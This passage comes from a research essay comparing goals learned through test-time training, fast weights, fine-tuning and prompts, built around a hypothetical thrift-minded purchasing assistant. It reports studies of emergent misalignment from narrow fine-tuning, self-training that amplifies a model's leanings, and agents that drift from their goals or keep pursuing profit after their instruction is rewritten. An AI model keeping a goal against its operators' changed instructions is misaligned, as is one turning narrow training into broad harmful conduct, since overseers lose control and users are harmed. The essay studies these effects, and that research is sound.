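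The choice of target strongly affects what the layers retain. Ouyang and colleagues compared several targets using the same data, computing power and placement of the fast weights. At every text length, a target based on the layer's internal state at the next position scored at least five points higher on RULER than targets that blended several neighbouring positions. *Mem-TTT* compared two ways of training the outer loop on equal budgets, and found that training the memory directly on recall made it retrieve the right item 3.2 times as often as training it only through the robot's actions.

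For the reading assistant, key-value binding most naturally produces a record. That record can lead to cheap bookings only if the frozen parts of the network have learned to use such records when choosing what to do. A network trained only to predict text might use the record only to complete the next invoice.

### Fast weights in agents that act

Agents built for games and robotics provide better evidence, because their developers train them to act on what the fast weights contain. In many of these agents, however, the goal comes from outside the fast weights. *DRDT3* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2025) adds a TTT layer to a version of the Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction. At each step, the agent receives the situation and the return-to-go, which is the total reward it should still collect, and predicts the next action. If a purchasing agent of this kind had to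 save 100 euros and its first choice saved 30, its next return-to-go would be 70.

The return-to-go works like an instruction, since an operator can change what the agent aims for by entering a different number. The TTT layer's inner loss measures only how well the layer reconstructs a version of its inputs, not how much reward the agent collects. On nine simulated movement tasks, the average score rose from 74.7 for the original Decision Transformer to 75.8 with the TTT layer. The TTT version did better on five tasks and worse on three. Adding a network that refines each action raised the average to 83.6. The agent uses only the last six steps as context, so its fast weights have little time to acquire anything lasting.

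Recent robots similarly receive their goals separately and use fast weights for memory. The agent in *NavTTT* (2026) receives its destination as a written instruction, and its fast weights store what it observes on the way. *T4CT* (2026) and *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) also use fast weights to remember earlier observations, and reset the weights at the start of every episode.

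Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, tested something closer to a goal. They added TTT layers to a robot's action network and had the robot build electronic circuits from components on a table. The robot first received a video of a person assembling a circuit, then had to build the same one. The written prompt was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build. The robot succeeded in six of ten trials with a configuration that was not used in training. A version with Gated DeltaNet layers instead never succeeded. It picked up the wrong components or assembled them in the wrong order.

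Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient descent, which they say Gated DeltaNet does not use. That explanation is doubtful, because Gated DeltaNet's delta rule is itself a gradient step on a small linear model. The difference more likely arose because their small model was a two-layer network. When they replaced it with a linear one on another task, building a toy car, the robot's score fell by 27 per cent.

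The circuit experiment shows that fast weights can determine what a robot tries to build, so they hold more than an unused record. But the outer loop had trained the robot on pairs of videos and robot runs in which copying the video was always correct. The fast weights may therefore have held only a record of the demonstrated circuit, while the frozen weights held the tendency to copy it. Removing a component halfway through would have been a useful additional test. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with the toy car, and the robot replaced a missing roof in 15 of 20 trials. However, the robot had learned to build that car in ordinary training, which included half an hour of examples with removed parts.

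In some training runs, a person took over whenever the robot made a mistake. All the actions updated the fast weights, but the robot was trained to imitate only the person's corrections. This improved performance on the toy car by 36 per cent, and when the robot missed a screw with its drill, it would now lift its arm and try again. The most plausible explanation is that the frozen weights had learned which results need correcting and the fast weights recorded what had just gone wrong, although the resulting behaviour resembles holding to a standard.

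*TTT in VLA Models* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attempt that failed. The researchers added TTT layers to two other robot systems and trained them on pairs of human demonstrations and robot runs, but the demonstrations did not consistently determine which object the robot chose. Even after the researchers reduced each demonstration to a single image, the real robot still tended to choose cups in certain fixed positions. They had limited computing power and did not establish the cause. The result still suggests that an existing bias in the frozen weights can outweigh whatever the fast weights have recorded.

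No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether fast weights can hold a goal such as thrift, a value or a personality. The closest is the circuit experiment, which used one kind of task, ten trials and a robot trained to copy.

### One loss at the end of the network

End-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), which the reading assistant uses, replaces the separate losses with a single loss, the error in predicting the next token at the end of the network. Tandon and colleagues update only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Attention, normalisation and the layers that convert tokens into vectors stay fixed in the inner loop, because updating them there made the outer loop unstable.

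Each block that changes also contains a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Tandon and colleagues made the MLPs narrower throughout the network to keep the parameter count the same. They did not examine whether the fixed MLPs also preserve dispositions from earlier training. If the fixed MLPs do, the reading assistant would keep its fine-tuned readiness to serve customers while another part of the same block learned from the invoices.

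Using the final loss improved prediction. In tests of models with 760 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.827 without fast weights, 2.818 with key-value layers, and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. As texts grew to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E kept a constant advantage over full attention in predicting books, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. At that length, TTT-E2E was also 2.7 times as fast as full attention at processing text.

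Part of this advantage was already present during the first thousand tokens, before TTT-E2E had taken a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the immediate text, because later updates will prepare the network for what follows. The outer loop therefore accounts for some of the lower loss.

At the same size, TTT-E2E did far worse than full attention at finding a specific item hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens:

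| Hidden item | Full attention | Sliding window, no updates | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Long random identifier | 64% | 5% | 3% |

The attention window covers about 6 per cent of the text. TTT-E2E did roughly as well as a model that could find an item only when it lay inside the window. Its updates improved prediction without storing the items.

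TTT-E2E may therefore acquire a tendency more easily than a record, even though a record seems simpler. If the company's preference for low costs appears in only one sentence of the spending policy, that sentence affects one update. The pattern of choosing the lower bid runs through hundreds of invoices and could affect nearly every update. The reading assistant might come to favour cheap options without being able to quote the policy. However, the model might retain the policy better than these tests suggest, because a spending policy is less arbitrary than a random identifier and helps to predict the invoices after it.

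The next-token loss also acts directly on what the system produces. A key-value update improves a layer's ability to predict a value from its key, while a TTT-E2E update makes the words in the file more probable. Since a language model places orders by writing text, changing which words are probable can change what it buys. The resulting tendency might still be narrow, because raising the probability of "accepted the lower bid" in meeting minutes need not affect which flight to Madrid the model chooses.

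### Training on its own bookings

TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, about a thousand tokens at a time, so the assistant's earlier bookings can affect its later ones. A small calculation shows when this would strengthen a tendency.

Suppose the assistant chooses between a cheap flight and an expensive one, and gives the cheap one a probability p. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 when both are equally likely and rise as the cheap flight becomes more likely. With a step size η, a gradient step on the prediction loss changes them as follows:

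- After a cheap booking, the log-odds rise by η(1 − p).
- After an expensive booking, they fall by ηp.

If the assistant books the cheap flight as often as its probability p implies, the average change is pη(1 − p) − (1 − p)ηp, which is zero. Training on its own bookings then makes its preference vary randomly but does not shift it on average.

Developers often make a model choose likely words more often than its probabilities imply, because this gives more reliable text. If the assistant gives the cheap flight a probability of p but books it with frequency q, the average change is η(q − p), where η is the step size. A model that always takes the most likely option has a q of 1 whenever p is above one half. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting probability of 60 per cent, ten such bookings raise the probability of the cheap flight to about 85 per cent. Starting from 40 per cent, ten expensive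 bookings lower it to about 15 per cent. The updates turn a slight leaning in either direction into a strong one, without any measure of how much money the bookings saved.

The formula also predicts that training on choices the model already makes with high probability changes it little. If the words "keep spending low" are still in the attention window and make a cheap booking 99 per cent certain, each booking raises the log-odds by only 0.005. Self-training would have most effect on weak leanings left over from the file. A real update is more complicated than this calculation, because it changes millions of weights at once and averages over a thousand tokens, most of them unrelated to the choice of flight. If the assistant explains each booking, the tokens in the explanation might matter too. An explanation such as "the company prefers to economise" makes explicit what the invoices only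 implied, and the next update would make that statement more probable.

The available evidence is limited. Tandon and colleagues gave their 3-billion-parameter models 8,000 tokens from books and let them continue for another 8,000, enough to fill about eight batches. A separate language model found the TTT-E2E texts more predictable than those from full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. Training on their own output evidently did not ruin the models' text, but nobody measured whether it strengthened any preference. The models also had not been fine-tuned for conversation. Ouyang and colleagues' method avoids the issue because it never trains on the answer.

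Tandon and colleagues also suggest training a model on text it generates for the purpose, such as a filtered version of what it has just read or a review of earlier passages. Filtering could make this a simple form of learning from reward. If a filter kept only bookings below a price limit, every update would favour cheap flights, even if the assistant initially chose them 40 per cent of the time.

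### Rewards from a majority vote

A system that learns from reward after release needs a source of reward, but new questions usually come without answers. Test-time reinforcement learning, the method in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the model answer each question 64 times and treats its most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

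On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, although its score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others. In another experiment, a smaller model's single answers after training were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. The votes improved along with the model, so the reward was not limited by what the model knew at the start.

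The method can work even when the vote is usually wrong, because scattered mistakes do little harm. On the competition problems, the most common answer was correct only 37 per cent of the time at first, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and ten attempts give 12 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, so two attempts are wrongly rewarded, while the other eight correctly receive nothing.

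Shared mistakes are more dangerous. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and then gets a larger share of the vote in each round. It proposes checking answers with external tools. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes documented cases in which this kind of training fails or collapses.

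If the reading assistant learned this way, it might draft 64 plans for the trip to Madrid. Suppose 20 choose the same cheap flight and the rest are spread over many alternatives. The cheap flight wins the vote, and training makes the assistant more likely to choose it again. If the file had left the assistant with a preference for business class, the same procedure would have strengthened that preference instead. The reward measures agreement among the assistant's own plans and contains no information about cost, so it can make a weak tendency strong but does not teach the assistant to judge plans by their price.

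The comparison with fast weights is also loose, because Zuo and colleagues trained on a whole set of test questions, made 80 passes over the competition problems, and did not reset the model after each question. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that do have fast weights, including on test data, but the aim is to make them better at predicting text.

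### Rewards from the problem itself

A reward from outside the model can measure real success. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on a single problem whose solutions a program can score. For a chip-programming task, the score depends on how fast the code runs, and code that gives wrong results scores zero. The method, TTT-Discover, generates 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps. It trains a rank-32 LoRA addition to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and costs about $500 per problem.

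Standard reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the best attempts. With reward R and a setting β, an attempt's weight in the update is:

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts) − 1

Suppose three travel plans earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the money they save. Subtracting the average reward would give them weights of −1, 0 and 1. With β set to 1, the formula gives −0.73, −0.27 and 1.00, so training discourages the middling plan too. The full method also adjusts β during training, penalises moving too far from the original model, and stores earlier attempts so that new attempts can build on promising ones.

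TTT-Discover lowered the best known bound for a 1955 problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Its code for one type of graphics processor ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It did not beat the best known result on a second mathematical inequality or the best human entry in another programming competition.

To find out whether the training itself mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the programming task without parts of the method:

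| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Builds on earlier attempts, no training | 2,061 |
| Trains on average reward, starts afresh each time | 5,329 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Training made a large difference when the model could build on its earlier attempts, but ordinary reward training from scratch made almost none. Feedback on success therefore changed what the model tended to produce, but the effect depended on the training setup.

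An assistant trained this way could, for example, spend an afternoon working out how to move a company's 300 employees to a conference as cheaply as possible. It would propose thousands of plans, be scored on how much money each one saved, and become better at finding cheap ones. On the view that only feedback on success makes a goal trained, finding cheap plans is the best candidate for a trained goal acquired during use, because the assistant's own successes and failures shaped it. The company could still discard the changed weights that evening. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the trained model "merely a means" because they want to keep only the best solution.

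Even here, the standard might remain outside the model, because a separate program calculates the savings and the model receives a description of the problem with every attempt. An engineer could test whether the weights now encode a standard by removing the program and the description, then asking the model to choose between two unfamiliar plans, one with low fares but expensive hotels and one that costs less overall. If it picks the plan with the lower total, and the original model does not, learning has given it a way to judge cost without the program. If it picks the plan with the low fares, it has learned only which kinds of plan used to score well.

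## Whether goals learned in weights behave differently from goals given in context

Researchers have often taught the same material to one copy of a model through its context and to another by fine-tuning, then compared the two. No published study appears to have tested the same goal given by prompt, by fast weights and by fine-tuning, so predictions about the reading assistant rest mostly on comparisons between the other two budget assistants. Those comparisons are relevant to all four properties in the graded view: duration, reach, resistance to contrary instructions, and integration with other goals.

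### The same facts by two routes

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) studies facts instead of goals, which made it possible to control what the model could have learned beforehand. Gemini 1.5 Flash received invented material either in context or through fine-tuning. One dataset has 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities the name always comes before the description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. With the dataset in context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning it was almost never right, because it chose names that had been the correct completion of other training sentences.

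The gap was smaller when the facts formed a larger structure. In a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts. Context still helped more, except when the material contained only one fact about a category. In that case, context helped little.

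These results concern how widely a model can apply what it has learned. An assistant fine-tuned on the sentence "Orders over 500 euros go to Ms Ortega" might send her the right orders and still be unable to say what she approves. But this also depended on what the training text spelled out. When Lampinen and colleagues added model-written rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the material to the training data, fine-tuning often generalized better than putting the material in context.

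TTT-E2E, the method in the reading assistant, also learns by predicting text in the order it arrives, so it may have the same trouble with reversals. Two differences could help. An outer loop has prepared its weights for this kind of update, and TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, which could include some of the missing inferences.

Training a model's weights seems to work better for style than for facts. *InterviewSim* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could imitate real people based on their interviews. With 100 of a person's answers in context, the model scored 74.8% for personality similarity, and its contradiction ratio, a measure of factual conflict, was 13.8%. A LoRA adapter trained on about 1,375 answers per person raised similarity to 77.8%, but the contradiction ratio rose to 16.6%. The comparison is uneven because the adapter had almost 14 times as many examples, but it still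 did worse on facts. TTT-E2E's poor results on hidden passkeys fit this pattern.

### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

The most studied case of training changing behaviour more widely than expected is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers less than 5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rate varied greatly between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm.

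Nikita Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing any weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They rated the harmfulness of answers to 2,000 ordinary user prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each prompt was from the insecure-code training data in the original model's internal activations.

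| Route | Average harmfulness | Correlation with distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to act evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data and better as the resemblance decreased. Misconduct induced by prompting had no consistent relation to this resemblance. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give a model an evil character, as a prompt might.

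The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. The prompted models had never received the insecure code, so their behaviour had little reason to depend on distance from it. A fairer test would measure distance from the eight evil answers. The correlation also varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, it was −0.66 for one model, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another. The fine-tuning result is stronger, since the correlation was clearly negative in all four models.

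If fast weights behave like fine-tuned ones here, the reading assistant should economise most on requests that resemble the invoices, such as orders for paper, and less in a chat about a conference trip. The form of the material could also matter. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment after fine-tuning fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

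### Examples to follow and documents to consult

The effect of material in context depends heavily on how the prompt presents it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini 3.1 Pro model eight pieces of harmful financial or sporting advice, either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. They asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. When the advice was presented as documents, fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Presenting the same advice as examples raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports.

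In a follow-up with the financial advice, Liu, Wang and colleagues kept the documents but asked the model to continue their style and attitude. The rate rose from zero to 68 per cent, so the question-and-answer layout was not responsible for the gap between examples and documents. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap and several other models showed none, which means the gap is not a general feature of learning from context.

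A step of gradient descent on the next-token loss makes a file's words more probable, whether the file contains examples to follow or evidence to assess. A model might treat the reading assistant's documents as mere information while they remain in context. Once the documents have changed the fast weights, however, they might give the model a tendency to act as they describe.

The way examples are presented could still affect what the network learns, because the update adjusts how it responds to all the preceding text, including any label such as "examples of poor purchasing". *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that describing a trait in the prompt during fine-tuning can make that trait less common in other contexts. Nobody appears to have tested whether such labels limit what fast weights learn.

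### What determines how far a behaviour spreads

A model may rarely show a behaviour outside the training domain simply because it barely learned the behaviour. To separate how well a behaviour was learned from how far it spreads, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show it inside and outside the training domain. The paper converts each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of cases below it. A rate of 50 per cent has a probit of 0, and a rate of 84 per cent has a probit of about 1. When the two probits were plotted against each other, models from the Qwen and Llama families fell roughly on the same straight line.

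Suppose the line for thrift is

outside = 0.5 × inside − 1

If training raises thrift on flights from 50 to 84 per cent, thrift on other purchases rises from 16 to 31 per cent. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved the two rates together, so a gentler update reduced the spread to other purchases mainly by weakening thrift on flights.

The choice of which layers learn could affect how quickly a learned behaviour weakens outside its own domain. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers kept the behaviour strong in its own domain and reduced it elsewhere. TTT-E2E changes only the last quarter of the network's blocks, so thrift learned this way might spread less to other domains than equally strong thrift learned by fine-tuning the whole model. This extrapolates from lasting changes and harmful conduct to temporary changes and shopping, but researchers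 could easily test it.

A goal with more reach is not always better. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned good behaviour in one setting and carried it into settings where it was wrong. In tests on gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent, although every training example was appropriate in its original setting. A purchasing assistant that learns to choose the cheapest paper and then chooses the cheapest safety helmets has the same problem. Its preference for low prices has wide reach but is poorly integrated with its other goals.

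### Whether models can describe what they learned

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to take risks or write insecure code could describe these tendencies with no examples in context. This is indirect evidence of integration, because a model that can describe a learned tendency may also be able to take it into account when pursuing other goals.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when their behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. After each stage, they tested how harmful the models were and asked them to rate themselves. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the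 original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness.

| Latest training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings moved in the same direction as their behaviour, but after the correct trivia answers, self-rated harmfulness fell much further than measured harmfulness. A model that rated itself nearly harmless could still give harmful answers. The measure of harmfulness counted only the worst of ten responses to each question, which may explain part of the difference. A model inclined to say shocking things might also call itself evil without any insight into its behaviour, which could explain the high ratings after bad training.

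In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models the harder task of predicting how often they would do things like give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to know how AI assistants tend to behave but little about themselves in particular. The two papers are compatible if models can report a large change from fine-tuning but not the smaller differences between ordinary models.

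The change need not involve many weights. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough for a model to describe its learned behaviour, so fast weights could plausibly be enough too. A test would have to run after the file had left the attention window, because otherwise the reading assistant could infer the answer from the invoices.

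### Common and separate mechanisms

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a trained goal and a prompted one work the same way inside the model. Han and colleagues looked for the internal patterns behind ten values, including achievement and security. For each value, they averaged the model's activations over responses that expressed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. They did this once with no instruction and once with a prompt to prioritise that value. Adding such a vector to a model's activations should make the model express the value more.

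On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the vectors from trained values raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.74 points on average, and the vectors from prompted values raised them by 2.21. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. After that, the trained vectors added only 0.47 points, while the prompted ones added 1.62. Most of the effect of a trained value therefore came from a component that prompting also used, but prompting used other components as well.

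Part of that extra component was similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues interpret it as a general tendency to comply with instructions. The neurons specific to trained values tended to respond to situations, such as a person overcoming a setback, while those specific to prompted values responded more to definitions and keywords. The same method could show whether the reading assistant's thrift is more like a trained value or a prompted one. If the vector for thrift contains the compliance component, the network is using the file somewhat as it would use an instruction, even though the file now affects it through the weights.

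### Goals that drift and goals that outlast their prompts

An agent can drift from a goal given in its prompt even while the prompt is still in context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the agent then received news stories and emails from colleagues that pushed it towards the opposite goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only the stated goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

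Later models resisted the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly models from 2025, and all except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. When the newer models took over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

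Another of their experiments bears directly on the difference between prompted and trained goals. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its original instruction to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

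The models that failed to switch kept pursuing the prompted goal after the sentence that introduced it was gone. Their weights had not changed, so the record of their own earlier trades must have kept them pursuing it. Deleting an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether a goal was only prompted, unless the tester also deletes the record of what the system did while following it. With fast weights, deleting both would still not be enough, because the earlier trades would have changed the weights too.

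Trained dispositions can also be hard to change with prompts. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), post-training makes models so inclined to be helpful and knowledgeable that they struggle to follow system prompts that call for other behavior. The paper's method compares a model's output probabilities under the desired prompt with those under a default prompt, then amplifies the difference. On one benchmark, this raised the rate at which models refused requests by up to 45 percentage points. But helpfulness comes from a vast amount of training, and training fast weights on one company's file would probably not produce a disposition nearly as hard to override.

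### Learning divided between text and weights

The two routes can also work together on one task. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternate between improving a model's prompts and training its parameters. They call the prompts, which are ordinary text, "fast weights". In each cycle, a second language model reads the first model's attempts and suggests better prompts. The method keeps several prompts that work well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the parameters for a few steps while the prompts stay fixed.

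To find out whether the learning was in the prompts or the parameters, Tiwari and colleagues tested every combination of old and new prompts with old and new parameters. On a difficult fact-checking task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 21.2 per cent with both changes, 11.6 per cent with only the new parameters, and 10.6 per cent with only the new prompts. Removing the new prompts therefore cut the score by almost half. On mathematics, nearly all of the improvement, from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, came from the parameters.

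Joint training also disturbed the rest of the model less than reinforcement learning alone. At equal reward, the jointly trained models' output probabilities differed from the original model's by up to 70 per cent less. After training on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, a model's performance fell to almost zero when it went on to learn the fact-checking task, while the jointly trained model learned that task about as well as a fresh model. This result is relevant to integration because it suggests that putting task-specific lessons in text interferes less with everything else the weights do. It provides little evidence about how long a goal lasts in fast weights as usually defined, because the prompts were stored and reused instead of being reset.

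Tests of Hope, the architecture whose blocks update at different intervals, come closer to the middle case. Its designers converted Llama 3 models to Hope, continued pretraining them on 15 billion tokens, and then had them learn to sort texts into categories introduced in succession, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Hope was more accurate than both Llama models that relied on context alone and other methods for learning in sequence. This supports the idea that weights changed during use can retain earlier learning as new learning is added. But the models learned category labels, so a model that still recognises a lost-card query after learning 50 other categories has kept a skill. A goal would also have to persist when requests conflict with it.

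### An experiment with one goal and several routes

All of these studies change more than one thing at once. Fine-tuning usually has lasting effects, follows a different learning rule from fast weights, and uses more examples than a prompt does. An experiment could separate these factors by giving copies of one model the goal of low spending, and independently varying whether the goal is learned in weights or given in context and what happens to it at the end of the session.

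| Route | What carries the goal | Update rules to compare | At the end of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The sentence "keep spending low" | None | Delete it, or restore it each time |
| File in context | The company's file, still within the attention window | None | Delete it, or restore it each time |
| Fast weights | The state after reading the file | Error-correcting, additive, regression | Reset the state, or keep it |
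| Fine-tuning | A LoRA adapter trained on the file | Next-token prediction, reward for savings | Remove the adapter, or keep it |

The last column matters most. Temporary adapters and permanent prompts are unusual, but without them we couldn't tell whether a difference came from using weights or from lasting longer. The comparison also needs a condition that keeps the file in context, because ten years of invoices give a model very different information from one clear sentence. A further condition could reward savings while the fast weights are learning, so that fine-tuning is not the only condition with reward.

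The model would need to follow instructions and have usable fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues' method makes this practical by adding fast weights to existing models, although each update rule would need its own outer-loop training. Researchers should keep the size of the changing state the same for every rule. Cai and colleagues did this for four fast-weight designs, and the designs' prediction losses on long books differed by only 0.0047, so changing the design need not make one model much more capable than another. Researchers should also vary the amount of training, because *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on matched data and found that the choice of objective had little effect on safety at small scales but a large effect at larger ones.

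Before measuring anything else, the researchers would adjust each version until it chose the cheaper flight equally often, say 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise a version that had learned thrift more strongly would also seem to have more reach, as the results of Mukherjee and colleagues imply. The tests could then be as follows:

- For duration, the researchers add 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of unrelated text and repeat the flight test after each. They then start a new session.
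- For reach, they request things that appear nowhere in the file, such as software licences and repairs.
- For resistance, they ask the assistant to ignore prices, and separately count how many invoices for expensive purchases it takes to reverse the preference.
- For integration, they offer a cheap flight that would miss the meeting, and ask the assistant to describe its own preferences with the file out of reach.

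A program could score nearly all of this from the orders, without relying on what the assistant says about itself. It would take many sessions, since Menon and colleagues found that most models varied considerably from run to run. Telling a rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 290 independent sessions per condition, at the 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

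The results could support or weaken each of the four views. If temporary adapters behaved like temporary prompts, and permanent adapters like permanent prompts, persistence would explain most of what people associate with trained goals. If the fast-weight versions resembled the adapters in reach and resistance after only one session, learning a goal in weights would matter apart from persistence. If additive and error-correcting updates gave similar results, the distinction drawn by a strict learning-rule view would have no visible effect on behaviour. If only the versions rewarded for savings cancelled a booking when a baggage fee made it the more expensive choice, that would be the best evidence so far that feedback on success produces a different kind of goal.
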